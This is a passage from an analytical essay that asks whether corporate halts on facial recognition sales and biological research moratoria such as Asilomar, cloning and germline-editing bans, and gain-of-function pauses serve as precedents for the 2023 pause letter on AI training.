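Microsoft followed the next day. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition to US police until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". He added that Microsoft had no US police customers for the technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020).

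Amazon also gave up little business. Clare Garvie, a Georgetown University researcher, searched public records and found only two US agencies that had used or tested Rekognition. Orlando's police had tried it and decided against it, which left the Washington County sheriff as Amazon's only known police customer. The sheriff responded to Amazon's announcement by suspending facial recognition indefinitely. Garvie called the halt an important symbolic step that would not really change how American police used the technology, because most of them bought from lesser-known companies such as NEC, Idemia and Cognitec.

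Buolamwini welcomed the decision and said she had not expected it, but Thorbecke (2020) reported in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition* that some advocacy groups dismissed it as a "public relations stunt". By contrast, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an industry-backed think tank, argued that the lack of national rules was keeping a valuable tool from police and making people less safe.

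The audits and the protests probably both mattered. Two years of evidence had not persuaded Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to police, and the companies acted within 17 days of Floyd's death. But the protests were about police violence in general, and it is hard to see why executives would have chosen to halt sales of this product without the earlier campaign.

### How the terms compare with the pause letter's

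| | What would stop | For how long | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Offering general-purpose facial recognition | No end date | Support for existing clients |
| Amazon | Police use of Rekognition | One year at first | Development, and sales to everyone else |
| Microsoft | Sales to US police | Until a national law | Development, and sales to everyone else |
| Pause letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Sales of existing systems, and other AI research |

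Amazon's halt and FLI's proposed pause were both meant to give lawmakers a fixed period to act. Amazon stopped selling Rekognition to police but could keep improving it. FLI's pause would instead have stopped OpenAI from training a successor to GPT-4, while letting it keep selling GPT-4 to anyone, including police.

IBM's halt was the broadest of the three because it applied to all customers. However, ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* cites a report that IBM would keep supporting existing clients.

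All three companies faced the risk that rivals would make the sales they gave up. Smith warned that if every responsible company left the market, only companies with fewer scruples would remain, so Congress had to act. Demis Hassabis objected to the pause letter on much the same grounds, saying that a moratorium would stop only those who agreed to it. Microsoft stopped anyway, which was easy because it had no police customers to lose. As with Maven, people who mainly objected to one company's involvement gained something when it stopped, even if its rivals continued. A pause at a single laboratory would not have given the letter's supporters a similar gain.

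### After the first year

Congress did not pass a law limiting police use of facial recognition during Amazon's one-year halt. The House passed a police reform bill with some limits on the technology in June 2020 and again in March 2021, but the Senate never passed it. A separate bill for a federal moratorium also failed. In May 2021, with the year almost over, Amazon extended its halt until further notice.

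This is a weakness of any halt with a fixed period. If lawmakers do nothing, the company has to decide whether to resume sales or extend the halt alone. Amazon could extend its halt because it was losing so little. The six-month pause proposed by the Future of Life Institute would have ended in September 2023, though no laboratory had paused. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the institute listed a tougher draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House, and conceded that much remained to be done. A laboratory that had stopped in March would have had to weigh that same list against the delay to its next product. Microsoft's halt avoids this problem because it lasts until there is a law.

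Congress has still not passed a national law on police use of facial recognition. States and cities have made their own rules, and some have loosened them. Virginia came close to a ban in 2021, but a year later it let police use programs that scored at least 98% for every demographic group in NIST's tests. Legislators had taken the complaint about accuracy seriously and decided that more accurate software would resolve it.

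The three companies have kept to their terms fairly well, with some untidiness at the edges:

- **IBM** won a British government contract in 2023 for a biometrics system that includes face matching for police and immigration officers. It maintained that this was not a general-purpose product.
- **Amazon** left it unclear for years how far its halt applied to federal agencies. In January 2024 a Justice Department list of AI projects included one in which the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to review images and video. The entry did not show that the FBI was matching faces.
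- **Microsoft** went further in 2024 and barred US police from using OpenAI's models for facial recognition through its cloud service. It thereby put a narrow restraint on the very models that FLI had worried about.

Police kept buying facial recognition from other companies. Clearview AI, which built its database from billions of photographs on websites and social media, sold to many American police forces. In 2025 US immigration agents began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan people's faces in the street and identify them. Garvie's prediction has held up, since the business grew even though three famous companies stayed out of most of it.

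### Whether FLI used the halts as a precedent

The Future of Life Institute wrote in the pause letter that society had "hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects". The examples in the letter's footnote are all biological, and so was the one the institute gave when it answered questions about precedents. It did not mention the facial recognition halts in either place.

The omission is a little odd, because AI companies had recently halted sales voluntarily while they waited for a law, and Bengio, who advised FLI on the text, had campaigned for one of these halts. But the halts would have fit FLI's sentence poorly. Nobody thought Rekognition was about to cause a catastrophe, and the companies had kept the technology and refused to sell it to some buyers.

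### The "Stochastic Parrots" authors reject the letter

FLI did cite Gebru, one of the people behind the audits, but for a different paper, which she wrote with the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender et al., 2021) asked whether language models can be too big and encouraged research in directions other than making them bigger. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings words together from patterns in its training text without understanding them. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper (she says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned) and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

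FLI put *Stochastic Parrots* first among its sources for the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The four women listed as its authors replied through DAIR on 31 March 2023. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* starts from the position that AI's harms "are real and present" and come from what people and companies do with automated systems.

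Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves two years before. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds drowned these out. They blamed longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI systems already do. They named three such harms and said FLI had addressed none of them:

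- Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that enrich a few.
- Synthetic media are spreading quickly, which reproduces oppression and pollutes the information people rely on.
- Power is collecting in a few hands, which makes inequality worse.

They also objected to FLI's language. People who hear that a program has a powerful mind may trust what it tells them and blame the program when something goes wrong. The four authors wanted the blame to fall on the builders. They called for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, tell people when they are looking at synthetic media, and answer for what their products do.

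Their last objection was about who gets to decide. The four agreed with FLI that unelected technology leaders shouldn't make such decisions, but they didn't want to leave them to academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley either. They wanted the people AI affects most to have a say, such as migrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI models. FLI had asked for time so that society could adapt to AI. The four answered that companies should build machines that suit people. They called the race to build larger models "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive" and said regulation could change those decisions. In a footnote, they added that FLI had listed eugenics among its "potentially catastrophic" technologies, although eugenics has done actual harm since the nineteenth century.

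This criticism is partly unfair to FLI. The pause letter warns about machines filling the news with "propaganda and untruth" and asks for watermarking and liability rules. But FLI did not mention the workers who clean up training data or the artists whose pictures went into it, and the critics were right that the letter's most dramatic passages concern minds that did not yet exist.

### FLI's reply

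Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. He defended the citation by saying that when FLI cites someone, "it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter.

This is a reasonable rule, but FLI seems to have broken it in the sentence about "human-competitive intelligence", a phrase the four authors quoted scornfully. Their paper supports the claim that large language models are risky, but not for the reason FLI gave.

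Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whom FLI had also cited, had a similar complaint. She had argued that present-day AI could already make nuclear war and climate change harder to manage, and told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do that. She also thought it "pretty rich" that Elon Musk had signed a warning about misinformation after what had happened to Twitter under his ownership. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whom FLI had cited too, had no objection and stood by the letter.

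FLI gave a fuller answer on its Q&A page, to which it referred Fox Business for the article *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Asked whether the letter meant it was unconcerned about present harms, FLI replied "Absolutely not". It listed discrimination, misinformation, the concentration of economic power, damage to jobs and the environment, and weapons, and thanked the scholars who had drawn attention to them. This answered the charge of indifference but not the charge that talk of future minds takes attention away from those harms, which doesn't depend on what FLI cared about.

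### Gebru and Bengio

In April 2019, Gebru and Bengio both signed a letter to Amazon. Four years later, Bengio helped FLI with the pause letter and signed it, while Gebru publicly rejected it.

Each of them could claim to be consistent, because the 2019 letter contained two arguments. The first was that Amazon should stop selling an immature technology for serious purposes until the public had debated it and legislators had made rules. Someone persuaded mainly by this argument could easily extend it from Rekognition to GPT-4. Bengio's signature in 2023 fits it well, although the reason he gave was how fast AI had advanced.

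The second argument was about evidence and responsibility. A named company was selling a product with a measured fault, which most affected dark-skinned women, to customers who could put people in jail. Gebru had helped to invent the measurement. FLI had no comparable evidence in 2023, because no audit could give an error rate for a model that nobody had trained, and such a model had no victims. Someone who thinks restraint should start from documented harm would find the pause letter much weaker than the letter to Amazon, even if, like Gebru, she had been warning about the size of language models for longer than FLI had.

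Gebru and her co-authors favored requiring laboratories to disclose training data and accept liability, which might have slowed OpenAI down more than a voluntary pause that it ignored. But they did not ask for a halt, so FLI lacked the support of some of the people in AI research with the most recent experience of getting large technology companies to stop selling a product.

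## The precedents offered for a pause: recombinant DNA, cloning, germline editing, gain-of-function research and eugenics

In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute gave four examples of technologies on which society had "hit pause": human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics. In its answers to questions about the letter, the institute added the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. These five precedents have less in common than the list suggests. Nobody paused eugenics in the ordinary sense of the word, whereas biologists did stop some recombinant DNA experiments and later resumed them under rules.

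### From weapons treaties to biology

The 2015 weapons letter, which Portside reprints, cited treaties as precedents instead. It noted that chemists and biologists had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and that physicists had supported those against nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers. FLI cited none of these treaties in 2023.

FLI doesn't seem to have explained why it changed precedents, but the difference between the two demands probably accounts for most of the change. A treaty is a good precedent for a campaign seeking one, but in 2023 FLI wanted laboratories to stop at once, and no treaty works that fast. Asilomar was the best-known case of researchers halting their own work. By citing biology, FLI also avoided comparing the laboratories, which it hoped to win over, with arms manufacturers. Asilomar also ended well, and FLI wrote that stepping back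 can build trust and "subsequently accelerate progress", an argument that would not fit a ban on nerve gas.

By 2023, the comparison between AI and recombinant DNA was already several years old. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites a 2015 study by Katja Grace, an AI safety researcher, who found that the worries at Asilomar resembled those about AI because both concerned a fairly novel risk that was hard to reason about. FLI held a conference at Asilomar in 2017 and named its AI principles after the place. The switch in 2023 was therefore less of a change of mind than it looks, since people worried about advanced AI were comparing it with genetic engineering in the same year that the weapons campaigners were citing treaties.

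Three months before the pause letter, Grace (2022) returned to the subject in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, listing technologies that people had held back for safety or ethical reasons, including recombinant DNA, human cloning and the genetic manipulation of humans. FLI may have taken its examples from her, but they are obvious, and its footnote cites no source.

The weapons treaties would have had one advantage as precedents, because some of them have lasted. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, count 188 members of the Biological Weapons Convention and report no documented case in 50 years of one state attacking another with a biological agent. But the convention would have been an awkward example for a letter that asked for a verifiable pause, because it has no system of verification and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous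 weapons programme for years after joining.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism, join it to DNA from another, and get bacteria to copy the result. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Mertz described the plan on a summer course in 1971. One of the teachers, Robert Pollack, was horrified and contacted Berg, and Mertz gave up the experiment. Two years later another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to put frog DNA into bacteria. The bacteria copied it, which suggested that they could copy almost any gene.

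On 26 July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment:

1. Giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it in nature.
2. Joining DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

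The halt was to last until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signatories asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They asked for care with other animal DNA, but did not ask anyone to stop working on it.

Rogers (2023), a journalist who had covered Asilomar for *Rolling Stone*, compared this letter with the pause letter and wrote that a first in the history of science had now happened again. Both groups wanted a temporary halt, a set of safety rules and a new body to oversee the work. Berg and his colleagues also admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", which makes their letter a good precedent for stopping before any harm has been measured. The main difference is who signed. The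 eleven signatories of 1974 included Berg, Boyer and Cohen, who ran some of the laboratories that would have done the experiments, whereas few of the 2023 signatories were doing work that the pause would have stopped.

Scientists universally observed the moratorium, although many had protested, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted seven months, about as long as the minimum FLI asked for. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, to decide whether to lift it, and they mostly did.

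*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) said that most recombinant DNA work should go ahead, with precautions in proportion to the risk. The lowest of its four levels of precaution required lab coats and banned eating at the bench, and the highest required air locks, filtered exhaust air and a shower on the way out. It said three kinds of experiment should still not be done: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

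FLI's version of these events is a little too favourable. It wrote that scientists had "halted experiments using recombinant DNA technology", when they had halted only two types. It also correctly credited the conference with prohibiting certain experiments and designing rules, but the conference mainly lifted a prohibition.

The NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines on 23 June 1976, with a scale of physical containment from P1 to P4 and a scale of biological containment from EK1 to EK3. For EK2, researchers had to use weakened *E. coli* of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. That is less reassuring than it sounds. A dense ten-litre culture contains roughly 10^13 bacteria, so if all of it escaped,

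10^13 ÷ 10^8 = 100,000

might survive. Weakened bacteria were therefore no substitute for physical barriers, and it made sense to limit the volume as well.

The guidelines came 23 months after the letter, even though microbiologists already had long experience of containing dangerous germs. AI developers had no comparable experience in 2023, so the safety protocols FLI wanted would probably have taken longer.

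The NIH enforced its guidelines mainly through money, because it paid for the vast majority of the research and could withdraw grants. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, but Congress passed none of them. The library writes that federal agencies compelled private companies to comply with the guidelines, while Imperiale and Casadevall write that the companies complied voluntarily. The announcement by NIH (1976) fits the second account better, because the agency applied the guidelines to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and only expected others to adopt them.

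Commercial pressure began during the moratorium. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, and several groups were soon competing to clone the gene for insulin. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid (a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the researcher's laboratory kept working with the resulting clones for a time after discovering the breach, and eventually destroyed them. Genentech legally avoided the strictest rules by building the insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells.

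Biologists kept to the halt while the work was academic, but the rules came under pressure once there was a race to develop a product. By then the risk also looked smaller, since nobody had been harmed by the *E. coli* experiments. The NIH relaxed the guidelines from January 1979.

### Human cloning

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Within days, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private researchers to hold off. In January 1998, European states opened a binding protocol against human cloning for signature, and dozens of countries have since passed laws against it. The United States has no federal ban, but some states have their own.

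The United Nations tried and failed to write a treaty against human cloning. France and Germany proposed one in 2001 that would have banned only reproductive cloning, meaning the birth of a cloned child. Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, but the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for medical research, which Britain, China and several others permitted. After more than three years of argument, the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration in March 2005, adopted by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity.

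The countries most opposed to cloning may have lost the chance of a treaty by asking for a broader one. Supporters of a general restraint on AI face a similar choice, since some governments that would support a ban on one use will not accept a limit on the research behind it.

The restraint on human cloning has held anyway. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby, but never offered any proof. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so cloning a person is probably possible, but hardly anyone wants to. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 attempts, and infertile couples have safer ways to have a child. This makes it hard to tell how much the laws have contributed.

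### Germline editing and He Jiankui

Germline modification means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in a way that later generations inherit. CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made this much easier after 2012. In 2015 a group that included Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser of Asilomar, urged scientists not to try germline modification in patients. That December an international summit in Washington concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed, though neither statement was binding.

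He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead regardless. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, trying to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. A third child was later born from an edited embryo. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

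Whether this halt succeeded depends on what one expects a halt to do. He Jiankui is the only person known to have broken it, almost all his colleagues condemned him, and his experiment led to stricter laws. By about 2020, some 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In the United States, Congress effectively prohibits it by forbidding the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to consider any application. But nobody stopped He Jiankui in time. Several American scientists knew something of his plans and did not report them publicly, and the world found out only after the twins were born.

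The editing of three children's genes is a serious matter for them but endangers no one else. The halt on germline editing could therefore survive the kind of breach that might have defeated the purpose of the AI pause FLI proposed.

*CRISPR-GPT for Agentic Automation of Gene-editing Experiments* (2024) describes an AI agent that helps scientists plan gene editing. If a user wants to edit human tissue, the agent shows a warning with a link to an international moratorium and asks the user to confirm having read it. This warning would not have stopped He, who knew the guidelines well. Commercial interest in embryo editing is growing. In 2025 Preventive, a Californian start-up, announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether the practice can be made safe.

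### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In 2011 two teams, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, made the H5N1 bird flu virus pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. After an outcry, 39 flu researchers announced in January 2012 that they would stop such work for 60 days, and they later extended the halt until January 2013. As in 1974, the researchers who signed were pausing their own experiments.

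The White House imposed the second halt in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories that year. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious, and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. Officials exempted some projects during the pause. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a review of the riskiest proposals before it would fund them. People still argue bitterly over whether the rules should have covered American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan.

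When FLI cited gain-of-function research in March 2023, the American pause on such experiments had ended more than five years earlier, and scientists had resumed them.

Policy has become much stricter since. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend or review funding for what the order called dangerous gain-of-function research, and the NIH stopped about 40 projects. A new policy followed in July 2026. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the policy covers all pathogens and bars federal funding for seven kinds of work, including making a pathogen spread more easily, helping one evade the immune system, and reviving an extinct one. An independent board, rather than the funding agencies, will review borderline proposals. Offenders can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. The government can't use the policy to control privately funded research,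 which would require a law from Congress.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who wanted tighter rules fear the wording is too vague. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of risky experiments, thought the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. About half of the 40 suspended projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. After fourteen years of argument, officials and scientists still disagree about which experiments are dangerous enough to stop. FLI's critics raised a similar problem with the AI pause letter, complaining that nobody could say what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant.

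### Why eugenics is the odd one out

Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and over the following decades American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them poor, disabled or Black. Nazi Germany sterilised around 400,000. Sweden kept its programme until the 1970s.

Eugenics is a strange example for FLI to choose. It was a government policy with victims from the start, whereas the letter was about stopping a technology before it caused its worst harm. FLI wanted governments to enforce a pause, but governments were responsible for the harm eugenics caused. No one set a date or a condition for resuming eugenics. The programmes ended slowly and at different times, as Nazi crimes discredited them, courts and campaigners attacked them, and legislatures repealed the laws.

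FLI may have meant only that people could use modern genetics to breed "better" humans and have mostly chosen not to. In that case the example makes more sense, but it largely repeats the ones about cloning and germline modification.

The organisers of Asilomar considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the control of research, but decided against it. At the opening session, Baltimore excluded the genetic engineering of humans and military uses from discussion. FLI's best precedent for a pause therefore left out germline modification, as well as the military uses that had been the whole subject of the 2015 weapons letter.

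### How well the precedents fit

Eugenics is too different to compare on the same terms. The other four can be set beside the pause that FLI wanted:

| | Commercial value | Who could do it | Detecting a breach | Who paid | How the halt ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Large, but still to come | A handful of laboratories | Hard, except through colleagues | Mostly the NIH in the US | Guidelines after 23 months |
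| Human cloning | Small | Few specialists | Hard before a birth | Governments and private clinics | It hasn't; many national bans |
| Germline editing | Uncertain, and growing | Many laboratories | Hard before a birth | Governments and private donors | It hasn't; stricter laws after 2018 |
| Gain-of-function research | Small | A small number of specialist laboratories | Hard | Mostly governments | Review of proposals from 2017 |
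| Training beyond GPT-4, 2023 | Very large | A handful of companies | Fairly easy | Investors and customers | No halt |

The pause seems to involve fewer actors than its precedents, and violations seem easier to detect. A very large training run is hard to hide, while He Jiankui needed only embryos, a microscope and a few colleagues to edit the human germline.

The comparison with AI looks much weaker on money. Cloned babies have almost no market, and gain-of-function experiments produce knowledge and publications rather than products to sell. Only recombinant DNA promised enormous profits, and that halt ended before the first company to exploit the technique was founded. FLI was asking companies to stop when they were already selling the technology. No funder had the power over AI laboratories that the NIH had over biologists. The American halts on gain-of-function research also relied on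 control of funding, and the 2026 policy still covers only federally funded work.

Recombinant DNA is the precedent closest in form to the pause FLI wanted, a short halt that would end in shared safety rules. But biologists could test whether they had been too cautious by feeding weakened bacteria to animals and measuring how many of the bacteria survived, and they could loosen the rules when the results were good. FLI's condition for resuming, safety "beyond a reasonable doubt", had no agreed test, so an AI laboratory would not have known what evidence to collect.

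The 1974 halt also crossed borders without a treaty. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization as a key actor in writing guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic. Canada and several European countries agreed to follow the American rules. Scientists who met at the same conferences and published in the same journals could hold each other to an agreement. AI researchers had similar ties in 2023, but their employers were competitors and decided what to train.

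### Grace and Maas on restraint

The two fullest defences of technological restraint came out in 2022, before the pause letter. Grace argued against people who feared advanced AI but dismissed slowing it down as hopeless. She thought they held the idea to an unfair standard, since they were willing to spend decades on extremely difficult technical research.

She mainly argues that people often leave valuable technologies alone. Besides genetics, her list includes nuclear power, geoengineering, new recreational drugs and much medical research. She writes that the FDA banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. She also thinks economic forces are weaker than most people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

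Grace thinks that restraint seldom needs a world government, because stigma or a general belief that something is a bad idea is enough. People stopped wearing Victorian clothes without a treaty, for example. Her other example is the genetic manipulation of humans, which countries that might gain from it have barely pursued, even though they have hardly coordinated. She argues that if an AI system really would destroy its makers, they have no more reason to build it than to build a useless machine.

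This last argument assumes that the makers share Grace's estimate of the danger. If they think the risk is 5% and the profits are vast, they will carry on, and she concedes that they may be stubbornly wrong. The strep vaccine is good evidence that a regulator can hold back a valuable technology for thirty years, but it is also a reason to worry about regulators. Grace herself calls such caution "probably-excessive". She replies that such caution happens all the time, so anyone who opposes slowing AI has to argue that slowing it would be wrong, not simply that it would be impossible.

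Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who worked on AI governance at CSER, looked for further cases and mentions a list of about 160 candidates. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he describes some of them, including radiological weapons, atomic aircraft and a Soviet version of the internet. By his count, states considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. He argues that restraint looks rarer than it is because historians and the public remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they dropped.

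A count of cases like these leaves open why people stopped. Maas suggests that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century partly because buyers found petrol engines more masculine, but poor batteries seem a more likely reason. If many of the 160 technologies didn't work well enough, they are weak evidence of whether people can give up one that does. Maas accepts that motives are hard to untangle, and insists only that fear of the risks, treaty commitments or public pressure decided a few of the cases.

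The nuclear programmes are his most impressive evidence, because nuclear weapons work. But nine countries have them, so most states' restraint has made the world safer without removing the danger.

Maas is cautious about applying these precedents to AI. He finds that states and companies have given up a technology most readily when its payoff was distant and uncertain, when one institution controlled its development, and when the public disliked it. He judges all three conditions to be weaker or absent for AI. The first two clearly were by March 2023, when ChatGPT was already on sale and several companies were competing. Public dislike was probably stronger than he expected, judging by polls on the pause.

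*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars compare AI with nuclear technology, cites Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that a single historical case proves little and that the record may be biased. The review also defends such comparisons, because the differences can be instructive even when the policy doesn't transfer. That seems right for recombinant DNA. The pause in that research is weak evidence that AI laboratories would have paused in 2023, but it helps show what they lacked, above all a funder that could refuse them money.

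*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more modest claim than FLI did. It cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept bans on research when they aren't sure they can contain a new threat, and the history supports that claim. The paper looks to governments to impose the restrictions that scientists don't adopt themselves.

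### Asilomar after fifty years

In February 2025 more than 300 people gathered at Asilomar for the anniversary. Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University and one of the organisers, told Michigan Public (2025) that the original meeting had become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in all sorts of ways. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that Campos distinguished three versions of the story. In one, scientists behaved responsibly and governed themselves well. In another, they disrupted valuable work for no good reason. In the third, a small elite protected itself from outside control.

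FLI told the first version, and Imperiale and Casadevall largely agree with it. They call the outcome a "remarkable success story" that led to human insulin, vaccines and hardier crops. But they also think the fears of 1975 were greatly overstated, which partly supports the second version. Whether the halt was a mistake depends on how much was lost, and seven months without two types of experiment was a small loss when nobody could yet estimate the danger. Berg himself seems to have found the question uncomfortable. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) opens with him unwilling to say whether he regretted speaking out.

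The third version is the most awkward for FLI, which wanted new regulators, because an AI company that hoped to avoid them could cite Asilomar at least as fairly. According to GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified food, Baltimore told an audience at MIT in 1974 that the coming Asilomar conference was a way of "avoiding governmental responses". Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, likewise argues that Asilomar's real legacy is scientific self-regulation rather than any particular rule.

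A less famous part of the recombinant DNA story, a moratorium in Cambridge, Massachusetts, would have suited FLI better. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that when Harvard planned a recombinant DNA laboratory there in 1976, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to know why anyone would put it in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a board of residents, including clerical workers, doctors and a former mayor. The board wanted proof that the research was safe "beyond all reasonable doubt", nearly the same standard that FLI demanded in 2023. In January 1977 the board let the work proceed under rules somewhat stricter than the NIH's.

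These rules did not drive the industry away. Greater Boston now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and about ninety communities there had passed their own rules by 2024. Scheffler argues that firms came to value local regulation because they and their investors could learn from it what the neighbours would tolerate. Boston's experience is the best support for FLI's claim that caution can speed up a field, though Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies to the area in any case. Also, elected officials called the halt using their existing public health powers, and the laboratories could not easily move.

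The anniversary meeting was broader than the original, covering biological weapons and AI as well as the escape of engineered organisms. Bossu (2025), in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, complains that the meeting failed to produce a joint statement. The organisers had planned instead for separate "entreaties", each of which needed at least 30 names. In 1975 about 150 people in a narrow field, most of whom did similar work, could agree on common rules. Including everyone with a stake in a technology makes a meeting fairer but also makes agreement less likely.

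### The debate on mirror life

Biologists have meanwhile started to debate a new halt to research, this time into mirror life. Many molecules in living things are either left-handed, like nearly all the amino acids in proteins, or right-handed, like the sugars in DNA. In a mirror bacterium, the handedness of these molecules would be reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules. Viruses that infect bacteria probably could not infect it either, so it might spread unchecked. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells themselves and gave it up.

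They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders not pay for attempts. The US policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for mirror life. As Huxiu points out, no government has yet banned it by law, and scientists disagree about whether a ban now is wise.

FLI could not have cited mirror bacteria in 2023, but the reasoning in that case is closer to the pause letter's than that of any precedent FLI did cite. The organism doesn't exist, the danger is theoretical, and a single release might be impossible to reverse. But mirror bacteria were also far easier to give up than AI, because they were at least a decade away, according to the scientists who raised the alarm, and no company was selling them.

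The 38 scientists did not want to stop research on single mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The difficulty is deciding where to draw the line between these molecules and a mirror bacterium. A mirror version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins in a cell, would make such drugs much easier to produce and also bring scientists a good deal closer to making a mirror bacterium.

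## Whether the earlier campaigns made a general pause look achievable

By March 2023, campaigners had got Google to leave Project Maven, KAIST to rule out autonomous weapons, and three companies to stop selling facial recognition to American police. They had also spent nine years in Geneva without getting a treaty. Statements from the time by the people behind the pause letter suggest that the earlier campaigns gave them contacts and practice but little optimism, and that they acted when they did because of new AI systems and the race between companies.

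### Four explanations

The earlier campaigns could have led to the pause letter in three ways, or they could have had very little to do with it:

1. Narrow successes encouraged the organisers. Google and Amazon had given way, so OpenAI might too. In that case, FLI should have cited those successes when it argued for a pause, and it should have expected at least some laboratories to stop.
2. The campaigns supplied contacts and know-how but no optimism. In that case, the same people and methods should turn up in 2023, but the organisers should have doubted that they would get what they asked for.
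3. Failure in Geneva taught the organisers to act early and to avoid bodies in which one state can block the rest. In that case, they should have been complaining about Geneva before the letter, and they should have addressed someone other than diplomats.
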